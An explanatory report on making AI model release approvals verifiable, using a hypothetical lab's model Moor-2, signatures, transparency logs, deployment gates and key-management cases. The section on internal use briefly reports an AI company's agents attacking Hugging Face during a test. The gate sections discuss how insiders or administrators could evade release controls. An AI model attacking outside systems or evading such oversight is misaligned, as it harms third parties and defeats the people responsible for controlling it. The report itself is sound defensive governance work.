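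She must specify whose signature she expects and which login provider should have confirmed the signer's identity. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the page for the OMS software, explains that signature verification has no sensible default settings. If the software accepted any identity, an intruder could alter Moor-2, sign it with his own Google account, and pass the check.

The identity can also belong to an automated system. Systems on several platforms can log in as themselves, so a training pipeline can sign a model as soon as training ends, even when no one is at work. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend signing during training and checking the signature every time someone uploads, deploys or builds on the model.

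Aldermoor's approvers could sign through Sigstore too, but their signatures would be only as secure as their logins. An intruder who has copied the session cookie for Frey's Google account may be able to get an identity token and use it to obtain a certificate in her name. Aldermoor therefore uses Sigstore for its pipeline, while its approvers keep using security keys to sign a challenge made from the record.

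### Permanent keys and company certificates

OMS also accepts ordinary key pairs and certificates from a company's own certificate authority. The signing methods differ mainly in what an intruder can do and what the signer depends on.

| | Plain key pair | Company certificate | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed, as far as a checker can tell | Whoever holds the key | The company, or a named employee | An account or an automated system |
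| What the checker needs beforehand | The public key | The company's root certificate | The expected identity, and Sigstore's own public keys |
| If an intruder copies the private key | He can sign until people stop trusting the key | He can sign until the certificate expires or the company revokes it | He has minutes, so he will probably go after the account instead |
| Signing on an isolated network | Possible | Possible | Only with a private Sigstore installation |

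CoSAI warns that attackers can use a leaked permanent key to sign malicious files, and cites the SolarWinds attack as an example. It's a poor example, because the intruders tampered with the company's build system and SolarWinds itself then signed the altered software, so a certificate that expired within minutes would not have helped. One better example is the theft of Microsoft's key, which has its own section. A lab that uses a permanent key can protect it with a hardware security module, which the OMS software supports.

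Short-lived certificates help when people change jobs, but only if the certificate authority checks whether they still hold the role. The public Sigstore authority would confirm with Samir Haddad's login provider that he still has an Aldermoor account, and would issue him a certificate even though he is no longer chief security officer. If Aldermoor ran a private installation, it could set up its own authority to check the register of approvers before issuing each certificate. Haddad would then not have a certificate that was valid until December.

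### DigiNotar and the invention of transparency logs

All these methods except the plain key pair rely on a certification authority, and an intruder can break into one. In the summer of 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of certificates for other people's websites, including Google's. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the connections of users in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but didn't warn the public. The fraud came to light at the end of August because Google's browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of the authorities Google used and rejected the certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

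Before that, Google had no practical way to learn that a certificate in its name existed, because certificate authorities didn't have to publish what they issued. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to change this, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, released the specification in 2013. Authorities enter their certificates in public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they didn't request. Sigstore applies the same idea to software and models.

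People who rely on a log need to check that an entry is in it and that nobody has changed the older ones, without downloading everything. The log's operator makes this possible by arranging the digests in a tree. Suppose the log has eight entries, A to H. The operator's server computes a digest of each, joins the digests in pairs and hashes every pair, and continues until one digest is left, the root:

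AB = SHA-256(digest of A ‖ digest of B), and likewise CD, EF and GH

ABCD = SHA-256(AB ‖ CD), and likewise EFGH

root = SHA-256(ABCD ‖ EFGH)

Suppose the Moor-2 approval is entry C. The auditor has C itself and needs only three more values: AB, EFGH and the digest of D. She hashes C, joins the result with the digest of D to get CD, joins AB with CD to get ABCD, and joins that with EFGH. If the result matches the published root, C is in the log. In a log with a million entries, she would need 20 values.

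Changing any old entry changes the root. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can ask the operator for a short proof that today's log still contains everything from yesterday. A dishonest operator could show the auditor one log and everyone else another, so people also have to compare the roots they receive.

A rogue insider can still sign a model as the company, because the log records signatures but doesn't prevent them. Sigstore's blog post is therefore wrong to claim that logging signatures stops insiders from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The signature does leave an entry, which will expose the insider if someone at the company is monitoring the log for its name. Sigstore's software page tells signers to do this monitoring, and a tool for it was still in development in October 2025.

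### Keeping the log private

If Aldermoor used the public log, competitors could watch for its pipeline's name and count the versions it signed. They would not see the weights, but they might guess when a release was near. The names of staff who signed would also be public.

A private log avoids this, but it is much weaker evidence because an auditor would have to trust Aldermoor. The lab would control the server and could rebuild the whole log without an embarrassing entry, and only its own employees would be in a position to notice.

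Aldermoor can get most of the benefit of both by keeping the log private and sending its root to the outside evaluator every evening. The root reveals nothing about the entries. If someone at the lab later removes an entry, or inserts one and dates it 4 March, the log will no longer match the roots the evaluator kept. Aldermoor already planned to send her the digest of each signed approval, but the root also covers refusals and withdrawn approvals, which a lab might be slower to volunteer. It can't cover a refusal that nobody logged, so the approvals site should log refusals automatically.

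### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. It signs them with a company certificate just before publication, and customers can download the certificate and check the files themselves. Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, is one of the models with a "Signed" badge. A customer can conclude from the badge that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but still depends on NVIDIA to have received the right files from Meta.

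Google has tested model signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model during upload, under the uploader's identity, and praises the process as "invisible to most users". This is a good way to protect files from tampering, but it would be a very poor way to record approvals, because people can't approve something through a signature they don't notice making.

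Fewer people seem to check model signatures than create them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies deliver models to their servers, checking signatures on download is still a manual step. Red Hat now ships a tool that checks a model's OMS signature before the model starts. The OMS software was still labeled "alpha" in October 2025.

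Even a signature that everyone checks proves only that a certain identity signed the files. NVIDIA could validly sign a model that nobody had reviewed. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal for logging the work of AI agents, adds that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed text includes every relevant fact.

CoSAI is less careful when it claims that signing makes a model's producer "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If Moor-2 helps someone attack a hospital, the signature will prove that Aldermoor released this exact model, which is more likely to help the hospital's legal case than Aldermoor's defense.

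CoSAI's three levels of maturity are more useful. At the first level, a signature connects a model to its creator. At the second, a chain of signatures connects it to the models and other components it came from. At the third, signed statements describe how the creator built the model and what properties it has, in a form that software can check against a company's policy. An approval belongs at the third level, and CoSAI says signers can add new kinds of statement to the format. The paper is guidance, and CoSAI states that it is not a standard.

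### An approval attestation for Moor-2

Aldermoor can use the same in-toto format for its approvals. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has one or more subjects identified by digest, a predicate type that specifies the kind of claim, and a predicate that contains the claim.

The in-toto project keeps a list of vetted predicate types. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* lists them as of June 2026, and none is named for human approval. Provenance, a type from the software-security framework SLSA, is for describing how somebody built a file. Another type is for test results. Projects may define their own, and one called autogov has done so for human review of source code. Aldermoor would define a type for release approvals:

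| Part of the statement | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Weights | 7c1e…a940 |
| | Settings, including safeguards | 03bd…5f17 |
| Predicate type | Kind of claim | Aldermoor release approval, version 1 |
| Predicate | Decision | Approved with conditions |
| | Scope | Access over the internet for 40 named business customers; the weights stay inside the lab |
| | Conditions | Cyberattack filter on; customers' use goes through monitoring |
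| | Rules | Release policy version 6; register of approvers, 5e07…c3d2 |
| | Evidence | Safety report, e58a…21cc; cyberattack test results, 88b4…170d |
| | Departures from the policy | One test stopped early after a server failure; explanation attached |
| | Expiry | 2 June 2027, or at any change to the weights or settings |

The statement has no field for the approvers' names, because a name in a signed statement isn't the same as that person's signature. Kainan and Hershman's format, for example, has fields for an accountable owner and for human reviewers, but the agent's software produces the statement. In their example, ada@myorg.com is both the owner and the only reviewer. A reader would have to trust the software's record that Ada reviewed anything, and she would have been reviewing work she was responsible for.

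At Aldermoor, the approvals site computes the finished statement's digest, b61d…08fe, and makes a separate challenge from it for each person. Frey, Pritchard and Goh touch their keys to approve, and Bielak touches his to confirm his review.

A DSSE envelope can hold several signatures, but a security key signs a package containing the challenge, not the statement itself, so ordinary in-toto software would reject the result. Aldermoor can store the four responses in a second file, sign both files with the site's own key and enter them in the log. The site's signature then shows whether the files have changed since signing, but it doesn't prove that anyone approved. A checker who verified only that signature would be trusting the site that the approvals took place.

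To verify the approval, the engineer's software should do the following:

1. Compute the digests of the weights and settings it is about to load, and compare them with the two subjects.
2. Make sure that the predicate type is the one for release approvals, so that nobody can pass off a signed test result as an approval.
3. Rebuild each person's challenge from the statement and check the response with the public key from the register.
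4. Count the approvals from people whom the register lists as eligible on that day. It needs three, and Bielak's review doesn't count.
5. Open the test results and compare the digests of the model the evaluator tested with the subjects of the approval.
6. Compare the planned use with the scope, the conditions and the expiry date.
7. Find the approval in the log, check that it is older than the release, and search for a later withdrawal.

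People might forget to search the log for a withdrawal, because everything else in the bundle would look correct. If Frey discovers a serious flaw on 9 March and the approvers withdraw their approval, the old attestation will still have valid signatures. If somebody deleted the withdrawal from the folder, the engineer would learn of it only from the log.

The software can save its result as a signed statement. SLSA's *verification summary* format has fields for the verifier, the time, the policy's digest, the attestations examined and whether the check passed. The format is meant to report how securely software was built, so Aldermoor would have to adapt it. An auditor could then use the statement to confirm that the check took place before launch. The next section covers software that blocks a model's launch without such a check.

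### Weights, prompts, filters and tools

Customers never use Moor-2's weights alone. Aldermoor also gives the model standing instructions (the system prompt), screens requests and answers with smaller models (classifiers), and decides which tools Moor-2 can use. A signature on the weights alone therefore can't establish what the approvers allowed.

Researchers have started to cover some of these parts with signatures. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that computes one digest for a model and its adapter, then ties the system prompt to each output. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) is closer to what Aldermoor needs. In that design, a public agency signs a list of approved digests in advance, covering the model,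 the prompt template, the marking criteria and the software that runs the model. The agency enters the list in a transparency log, so it can't later change its account of what it approved.

The simplest rule for Aldermoor would be to sign everything that affects the model's behaviour, but then every update to the cyberattack filter would need a new approval. The security team may want to update the filter every week as customers find ways around it, and such frequent approvals would bring back the problem of approvers who sign without reading.

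Aldermoor can avoid this by giving each part its own digest, with the settings digest as the root of a small manifest. The approvers could then let the security team replace the filter if the new version passes the same tests and two members of the team sign it. The approval would have to state this rule, and the engineer's software would have to follow the chain from the old filter to the new one. Switching on a new tool, such as access to customers' email, should always go back to the approvers. In borderline cases, it helps to ask whether the change could have altered the evaluators' results.

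### When the tested model isn't the released one

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on its benchmark of visual puzzles. The preview scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. The foundation also tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which scored only 53 per cent at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview.

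The released o3 did worse than the preview on a capability test, so the mix-up put nobody in danger. But approvers could read an entirely accurate safety report about a preview and learn little about the model they are releasing. The name "o3" didn't distinguish the two versions, but comparing their digests would have immediately shown that they were different.

Compression causes the same problem. Engineers often quantize a model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory, which changes the files and therefore the digest. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded the software environment used to make the files, so an outsider couldn't follow the records to reproduce a file and show that it came from the signed original. But in a trial with four repositories, Liu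 and Tsai added two missing details and reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

Aldermoor would do better to quantize Moor-2 before the tests, and to test, approve and release the same files. The person who quantizes the model could instead sign the result, but a dishonest one could just as easily sign a version with a hidden flaw.

The evaluator can include the digest in her report using in-toto's type for test results. According to in-toto's documentation, this type has fields for the configuration, the overall result and the tests that passed or failed. The subjects would be the weights and settings she tested. She should compute both digests herself on the test server, immediately before the run. If she copies them from an email, her report only shows which model Aldermoor told her she was testing.

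Evaluators often switch the filter off to find out what the model itself can do, and the settings digest will then differ from the approved one. Aldermoor needs at least two results for Moor-2, one with the filter off and one with the exact settings for release, and the approval should state which is which. The fifth check above has to allow for the different digest, or the engineer's software will reject a legitimate report.

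An evaluator who can reach Moor-2 only over the internet can't compute a digest of the weights. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement about what it ran. The environment measures the model, the tokenizer and the test set, and ties them to the resulting score. The evaluator then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of Aldermoor's staff.

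Moor-2's customers have the same difficulty after the release. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that a lab sign every answer its model gives with a key tied to the weights running on the server. Customers could then detect a swapped model, provided the key really is tied to those weights. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. Sharif intends it to become a standard, but the IETF hasn't endorsed it, and such drafts may be cited only as work in progress. The first version was due to expire on 2 October 2026, and Liu and Tsai cite a second version from August.

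Sharif's chain of signed statements runs from the training data through the weights, any quantized version and the server to the individual answer. The chain doesn't include a person's approval, and the server statement includes the digest of the weights but not of the system prompt or the filter. Aldermoor could add the digest of the approval attestation to the server statement. A customer who received a strange answer from Moor-2 could then ask the lab for the approval that covered the model on that server.

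## Google's deployment gate and multi-party approval in AI labs

The engineer who loads Moor-2 now has software that checks the approval. But if she can still load the model when the check fails, an impatient manager can tell her to ignore the warning. A deployment gate removes that option by blocking any release that lacks the required approvals. Google has used one for ordinary software for years. AI labs have published much less about theirs, and most of it is about access to the weights rather than the decision to release a model.

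### How a program gets past Google's gate

Google runs services such as Search, Maps and YouTube on a system called Borg, which assigns programs to machines in its data centres. Before Borg starts a program, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks whether it may run. Google launches more than 4 billion containers, or packaged programs, a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), so people couldn't do these checks by hand.

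The gate is meant to reduce insider risk. When Google (2019) announced its first paper on the system, it used this term for both employees who abuse their access and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. The gate works against both because neither can deploy a program alone.

Suppose an engineer called Ana wants to change the program that shows users their calendars. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, the change goes through these steps:

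1. Ana submits her change to Google's central store of source code. At least one other engineer has to approve it, and so do the owners of the calendar program.
2. A build system turns the source code into a program. It runs in a locked-down environment, separate from Ana, and signs a certificate that lists the sources and settings it used and the digest of the result.
3. A colleague responsible for running the calendar service asks Borg to start the program under that service's identity.
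4. Borg's central controller uses BAB to check the program against the service's policy. By default, Google must be able to trace the program back to readable source code, that code must come from the central store, and any settings must have gone through the same review as code.
5. If everything is in order, the controller issues the program a cryptographic certificate and starts it. Otherwise Borg doesn't start it, even though Ana's colleague was entitled to ask.
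6. The program uses the certificate to prove to other services, such as the calendar database, that it may have users' data. At least once a day, BAB compares running programs with the current policies and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply.

The certificate makes the gate hard to avoid. If Ana copied her unreviewed program to her own machine, it might run, but it couldn't get anyone's calendar from the database.

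The owners of each service write its policy, and any change to the policy is a code change that needs review. Services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy, and in rare cases Google lets other services opt out for a good reason. Google also exempts some iterative machine-learning work from human review before deployment and compensates with other controls, which it doesn't describe. The exemption makes sense because a researcher who changes her training code 50 times a day can't wait for a colleague to review each change. But a lot of the work at an AI lab is like this, so a lab that copied Google's rules would need a second gate between research and release.

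BAB doesn't stop two engineers who conspire from getting a harmful change through, unless the service's owners notice it.

### Dry runs and emergencies

Google first ran the gate in a dry-run mode, which logged violations without blocking the programs. Lees and Chuvakin report that this revealed existing problems, such as outdated software, but left staff spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically enforces the policy after only a brief trial to make sure the rules are correct.

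A lab has even more reason to keep the dry run short. In dry-run mode, the gate would log an unapproved model but still let it go out to customers. Aldermoor could test its gate on old releases instead. If the gate rejects a release that everyone agrees the approvers cleared, either the rule is wrong or the records are incomplete.

Sometimes Google has to run code that nobody has reviewed, for example to end an outage or because BAB itself has failed. An engineer can then override the gate with an emergency flag and must give a justification. BAB logs this with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check also looks for programs started this way. In its description, Google calls the override a last resort but gives no deadline for reviewing one afterwards and no figures on how often engineers use it.

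### What AI labs have published

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan to require a prompt on a hardware authentication device, a justification and another employee's approval for access to its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had put this into practice by May 2025. Employees use a physical security key, a second person approves each request when it is made, and access expires automatically after a limited period. In code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic also requires changes to be cryptographically signed, and some to undergo extra review.

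The security standard these protections were meant to satisfy covered only "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. It left out anyone who has permanent access or can request temporary access, a group that probably includes the engineers who load a model for release. Two-party control still makes theft harder for these people, but Anthropic didn't claim to be highly protected against them.

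OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar system. A service called AccessManager sends each access request to the approvers that a policy specifies. Access to storage that contains model weights needs approval from several people and expires unless someone renews it. Merging code into the branch from which OpenAI deploys its infrastructure also needs several people's approval. Like BAB, the admission controller on OpenAI's clusters checks a program before it starts. As OpenAI describes it, the controller limits the program's privileges and network access but doesn't check for a safety approval. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework again lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights.

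In a 2024 report on securing model weights for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for such defences, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though the labs don't publish this. A task force that includes security staff from the labs is now turning SL5 into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), calls for dual authorisation of critical operations on the most capable models. It also requires code to pass tests and carry a signature before it can run on the isolated systems that hold those models' weights.

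All of these measures are mainly meant to prevent theft and sabotage. The second person at Anthropic or OpenAI decides whether a colleague may access the weights, not whether the model is safe enough to release. But nobody can release a model without access to its weights, so a lab could make its existing access system require the release approval as well. This seems a much smaller step than building a new gate.

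None of these documents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI contains a release approval that an outsider could verify. An outsider would need at least the signed approval, a trustworthy copy of the approvers' public keys and some way to tell which weights the lab is running. The labs may keep good approval records internally. They have a reason not to publish them, because attackers could use a public list of approvers to choose targets.

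Anthropic is working on two things that could help an evaluator inside the company. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It has also begun signing all internal token traffic (the pieces of text its models read and write) and has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The signing has so far caught one rare and harmless fault. Combined with the digest in an approval, the prototype could show that the approved model is the one in use, but not that anyone approved it. The roadmap includes no commitment to give outsiders access to the records.

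### A gate for Moor-2

Aldermoor can enforce its gate by encrypting the model weights and keeping the key in a hardware security module. The module unlocks the weights for a production server only after the gate has confirmed a valid approval, so the key has the same function as the certificate in Google's system. Someone who copies the encrypted files to another server can't run the model.

1. **Request.** On Friday 5 March the product team opens release request 118. It specifies the digests of the weights and settings, the 40 customers and the evidence. If the team changes any of this, it has to open a new request.
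2. **Review.** The outside evaluator adds her signed test results. Bielak reviews the engineering section and signs on Monday morning.
3. **Three approvals.** Frey, Goh and Pritchard sign during the day. The gate counts the third approval at 15:30.
4. **Check.** On Tuesday at 08:00 the engineer asks to load Moor-2. The gate runs the checks described in the previous section, makes sure that all three approvals belong to request 118, and logs the result whether or not it unlocks the weights.
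5. **Staged launch.** The approval covers 40 customers, but the gate lets them in gradually.
6. **Expiry.** The approval ends on 2 June.

The request number comes from *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), which proposes a gate that AI agents must pass before deploying software. In the paper's example, the agent must collect signed statements from a testing system, a code-review system and a security scanner. Each statement contains the identifier of that request and an expiry time, and the gate rejects the request if a statement is missing, expired or meant for something else. Without the request number, someone at Aldermoor could collect two approvals for a request that the team later abandoned and use them for the next one.

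Besides approving or rejecting a model, a gate can quarantine it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes doing this when evidence is missing, and recording what is needed to fix the problem. If the evaluator forgot to sign her results, Moor-2 would stay locked and she would get a message, but Frey and the others wouldn't have to start again. Both papers are proposals. Tan and his co-authors planned to measure how well their gate works but hadn't yet reported results.

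Aldermoor's launch has three stages:

| Stage | Start | Customers | Needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | 2 | Two days without a serious incident |
| 2 | 11 March | 10 | Signed report from the monitoring team |
| 3 | 16 March | 40 | |

Any one of the approvers can halt the launch, without a second signature.

Expired approvals are harder to handle. Google's daily check notifies the owners of a program that no longer complies, but it doesn't stop the program. If Aldermoor did the same, Moor-2 could run for months on an expired approval despite repeated reminders. Cutting off 40 customers overnight would also be hard to defend, and everyone would expect the approvers to sign an extension without asking questions. So the gate sends the approvers a warning a month before the approval expires. If they haven't renewed it by 2 June, the gate moves customers back to an older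 model whose own approval is still valid.

### Who controls the gate

Someone who can't forge three signatures may find it easier to edit the gate's policy file so that it requires only one. Google guards against this by requiring review of every policy change. That wouldn't be enough at Aldermoor, because an engineer and a friendly reviewer could then remove a rule that requires three senior people's consent. The lab should require the same three approvals for a policy change as for a release. It could also delay each new policy by two days so that the other approvers have time to object.

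The gate's administrators are harder to guard against. They could replace its software with a version that accepts everything, or swap Frey's public key for one of their own. Google writes that it tightly controls the systems that enforce BAB, through automated requirements and additional manual controls, but gives no details. For companies that use the commercial version, Lees and Chuvakin recommend keeping the policy, the list of trusted signers and the signed statements in three separate projects. Aldermoor's IT department could run the gate, Goh's risk office could keep the register of approvers and the security team could manage the hardware module, with nobody working for more than one of them. An IT administrator could still alter the gate to approve a release, but would need someone in the security team to make the module accept the altered gate.

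People in two departments can still conspire, so an outside evaluator has to be able to discover it. The gate should store the original signed approvals, not just the word "approved", so that she can repeat the check on her own computer with public keys she received when the approvers enrolled. Even if an altered gate let Moor-2 through, it couldn't forge Frey's signature.

### Overrides and habits

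Suppose someone finds a way around Moor-2's cyberattack filter at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, and the security team has a new filter that hasn't yet passed the tests the approval requires. An emergency override makes sense in that case, but less so when the team uses it for the ninth time because the tests are slow and a customer is waiting.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, along with better measures of whether staff resolve them in time. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions are sometimes vital for research, with other controls to compensate. Neither company published the number of exceptions, so outsiders can't tell whether they are rare.

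Aldermoor can make emergencies rarer by never requiring an override for a safer action. One person can shut Moor-2 down or return it to an earlier approved version at any time. An override that keeps the model running with an untested change needs two people and ends after 24 hours. Goh reviews each override within a week, and the board receives the total every quarter. If the total keeps rising, the tests are probably too slow, and the lab should fix them before people get used to bypassing them.

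OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for training and testing that also favours stopping. If monitoring software detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule still relies on tired people to do this at night. A gate could pause the activity automatically when the 30 minutes are up.

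Reviewers can also start approving ordinary requests out of habit when there are many of them. Anthropic has Claude help review routine code changes, and OpenAI built GPT-4 into AccessManager to suggest which role an employee should request, relying on people to catch wrong suggestions. This probably improves the average decision. But a reviewer who has seen the model be right 500 times may not look closely at the next suggestion, in which case the second person isn't really checking it.

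Aldermoor's five approvers see only a few requests a year, which makes it easier to review each one carefully. The lab could also send them an occasional false request, such as one with another model's test results, after warning them to expect such checks. If three of them sign it, the gate will still block the release because the digests don't match, and the lab will learn that all three missed the error. Valid signatures alone don't show whether approvers checked what they signed.

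### Releases that don't pass through the gate

If Aldermoor let a cloud company run Moor-2 on the company's servers, the company's engineers could start the model without going through Aldermoor's gate, much as Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's clearance. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent security, including approval controls for model deployments. In its description of security for OpenAI for Countries, its programme with national governments, OpenAI promises to review models before deployment, since some may be too risky for certain environments. A contract gives the lab a legal claim if a partner breaks it, but doesn't prevent the breach. Aldermoor would do better to send the partner encrypted weights and keep the key behind its own gate, although this works only if the partner's staff can't copy the weights once a server has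 decrypted them.

The system prompt is easier to overlook because changing it doesn't feel like a release. Aldermoor should follow Google's rule that settings need the same review as code, and its settings digest does cover the prompt. But the gate computes that digest when a server starts. If the server then reads the prompt from a database that product managers can edit, someone could tell Moor-2 to help with "authorised" cyberattacks without triggering a new check. Google repeats its check at least once a day, but a model with 40 business customers can do a lot of harm in a day. Aldermoor's servers should accept a prompt only from the approved files, so that any change requires a restart and a new check.

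Internal use may be the largest gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, before anyone had asked for a release, so a release gate would have made no difference. Afterwards OpenAI hurriedly built what was in effect a gate for internal use. It paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined each workload before letting it resume. It also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools.

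Aldermoor's researchers need unlocked copies of Moor-2 long before anyone can approve a release, and they can't get three executives' signatures for every experiment. A lighter rule could require one approver's signature per project, with approval expiring after two weeks and no internet access for the model. Google similarly lets development programs run with fewer controls as long as they can't reach sensitive data. That is sensible for ordinary programs, which don't usually try to break out of their environment, but for a model that is good at cyberattacks, the lighter rule's safety depends on how well the test server is isolated.

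## Microsoft's stolen key and the DNS root key ceremony

Aldermoor's gate takes the approvers' public keys from the register of approvers. If the lab signs every version of the register with a separate key, the register key, then all approvals depend on that key.

Microsoft and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, both hold cryptographic keys that many others depend on. Spies stole one of Microsoft's, and the company couldn't work out how. ICANN uses its most important key on camera a few times a year, and nobody has reported it stolen.

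### The key that Microsoft didn't retire

When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token. The mail system checks the signature and opens the mailbox. A thief with the signing key can forge tokens, so he doesn't need anyone's password or security key.

In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, did this with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. The group read the email of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

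Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer signing keys infrequently and by hand, then stopped replacing them entirely in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had automated the process for business accounts and planned to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so before the intrusion. It also had no system to alert staff that an old key was still active.

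The stolen key was for consumer accounts, so it should have been useless against the State Department. But Microsoft's customers had asked for one place for their software to find the current public keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft set this up without adequately updating the software libraries that were supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, its business mail system accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

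Aldermoor could make the same mistake, because its test server and approvals site both have signing keys. If the gate only checks that a signature comes from a key the lab recognises, someone who controls the test server can approve a release. The register should list what each key is for, and the gate should reject an approval signed with the test server's key, even if the signature is valid.

### How a customer found the theft

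The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had bought a more expensive licence that included logs of mailbox access, and its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal. The analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

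Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into someone's device. Microsoft took ten days to discover that its identity system had never issued the hackers' tokens, even though their signatures were valid.

Aldermoor could look for such mismatches routinely. Every genuine signature from Frey should match a request on the approvals site, and she should remember signing it. If the site sends her a monthly list of everything signed with her key, she can spot an approval from a Saturday when she was on holiday, which an administrator who sees only the log would have no reason to doubt.

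Most of the other victims couldn't investigate properly because they didn't have the more expensive licence. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but logs later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft could turn on the better logging for the department from then on, but had no earlier logs to give it.

### What remained unexplained

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider who stole the key during its creation and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company said publicly that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November, but didn't correct its public statement until March 2024.

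The hackers had also got into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are probably connected but offered no specific evidence. It kept its standard logs for only 30 days, so the email theft may have started earlier than the official date of 15 May 2023. The investigators also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

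### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft invalidated the key in late June 2023, and in July it promised customers more security logs at no extra charge. In November it launched a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Rob Joyce, who had served on the review board that was very critical of Microsoft, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by the company to improve its foundational security.

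In a September 2024 progress report, Microsoft said it now kept the signing keys for both consumer and business logins in hardware security modules and rotated them automatically. The modules should make keys much harder to copy, and rotation should limit how long a stolen key is useful. But this is Microsoft's own account, and the company hadn't found out how the hackers got the key, so it's hard to be sure the new system would have stopped them.

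### The root key of the internet's name system

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a server. An attacker who fakes its answers can send people to a phishing site or redirect their email. DNSSEC, a security extension, protects against this with a chain of signatures. A single key at the top, the root key signing key, signs a set of working keys. These sign the root zone, the directory for top-level domains such as .org. Internet providers and companies run computers called resolvers that check the signatures, and each resolver needs a trusted copy of the top key's public half (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026).

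IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) permits the top key to be used only for signing the root's set of keys and proving that the operator still has the top key. IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root. Verisign, a company, operates the working keys. A month or two before each ceremony, it sends IANA the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter. This division of labour allows the top key to stay locked away for most of the year.

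There are two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, each with spare equipment. Ceremonies usually take place four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. A typical one goes roughly like this:

1. An administrator leads the group through a script that lists every step. Other staff control the safes.
2. At least three of seven crypto officers take their smartcards out of safe deposit boxes to which they hold the keys. None of them may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign.
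3. They insert the cards one at a time into a hardware security module, which won't work without three.
4. The module signs the keys for the next quarter. At least three officers have to stay for as long as it is active.
5. The staff switch the module off, seal the equipment in numbered tamper-evident bags and return it to the safes.

Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy. The PIN can be public because a thief would still need to get into the building, open the safes and obtain three officers' cards without anyone noticing.

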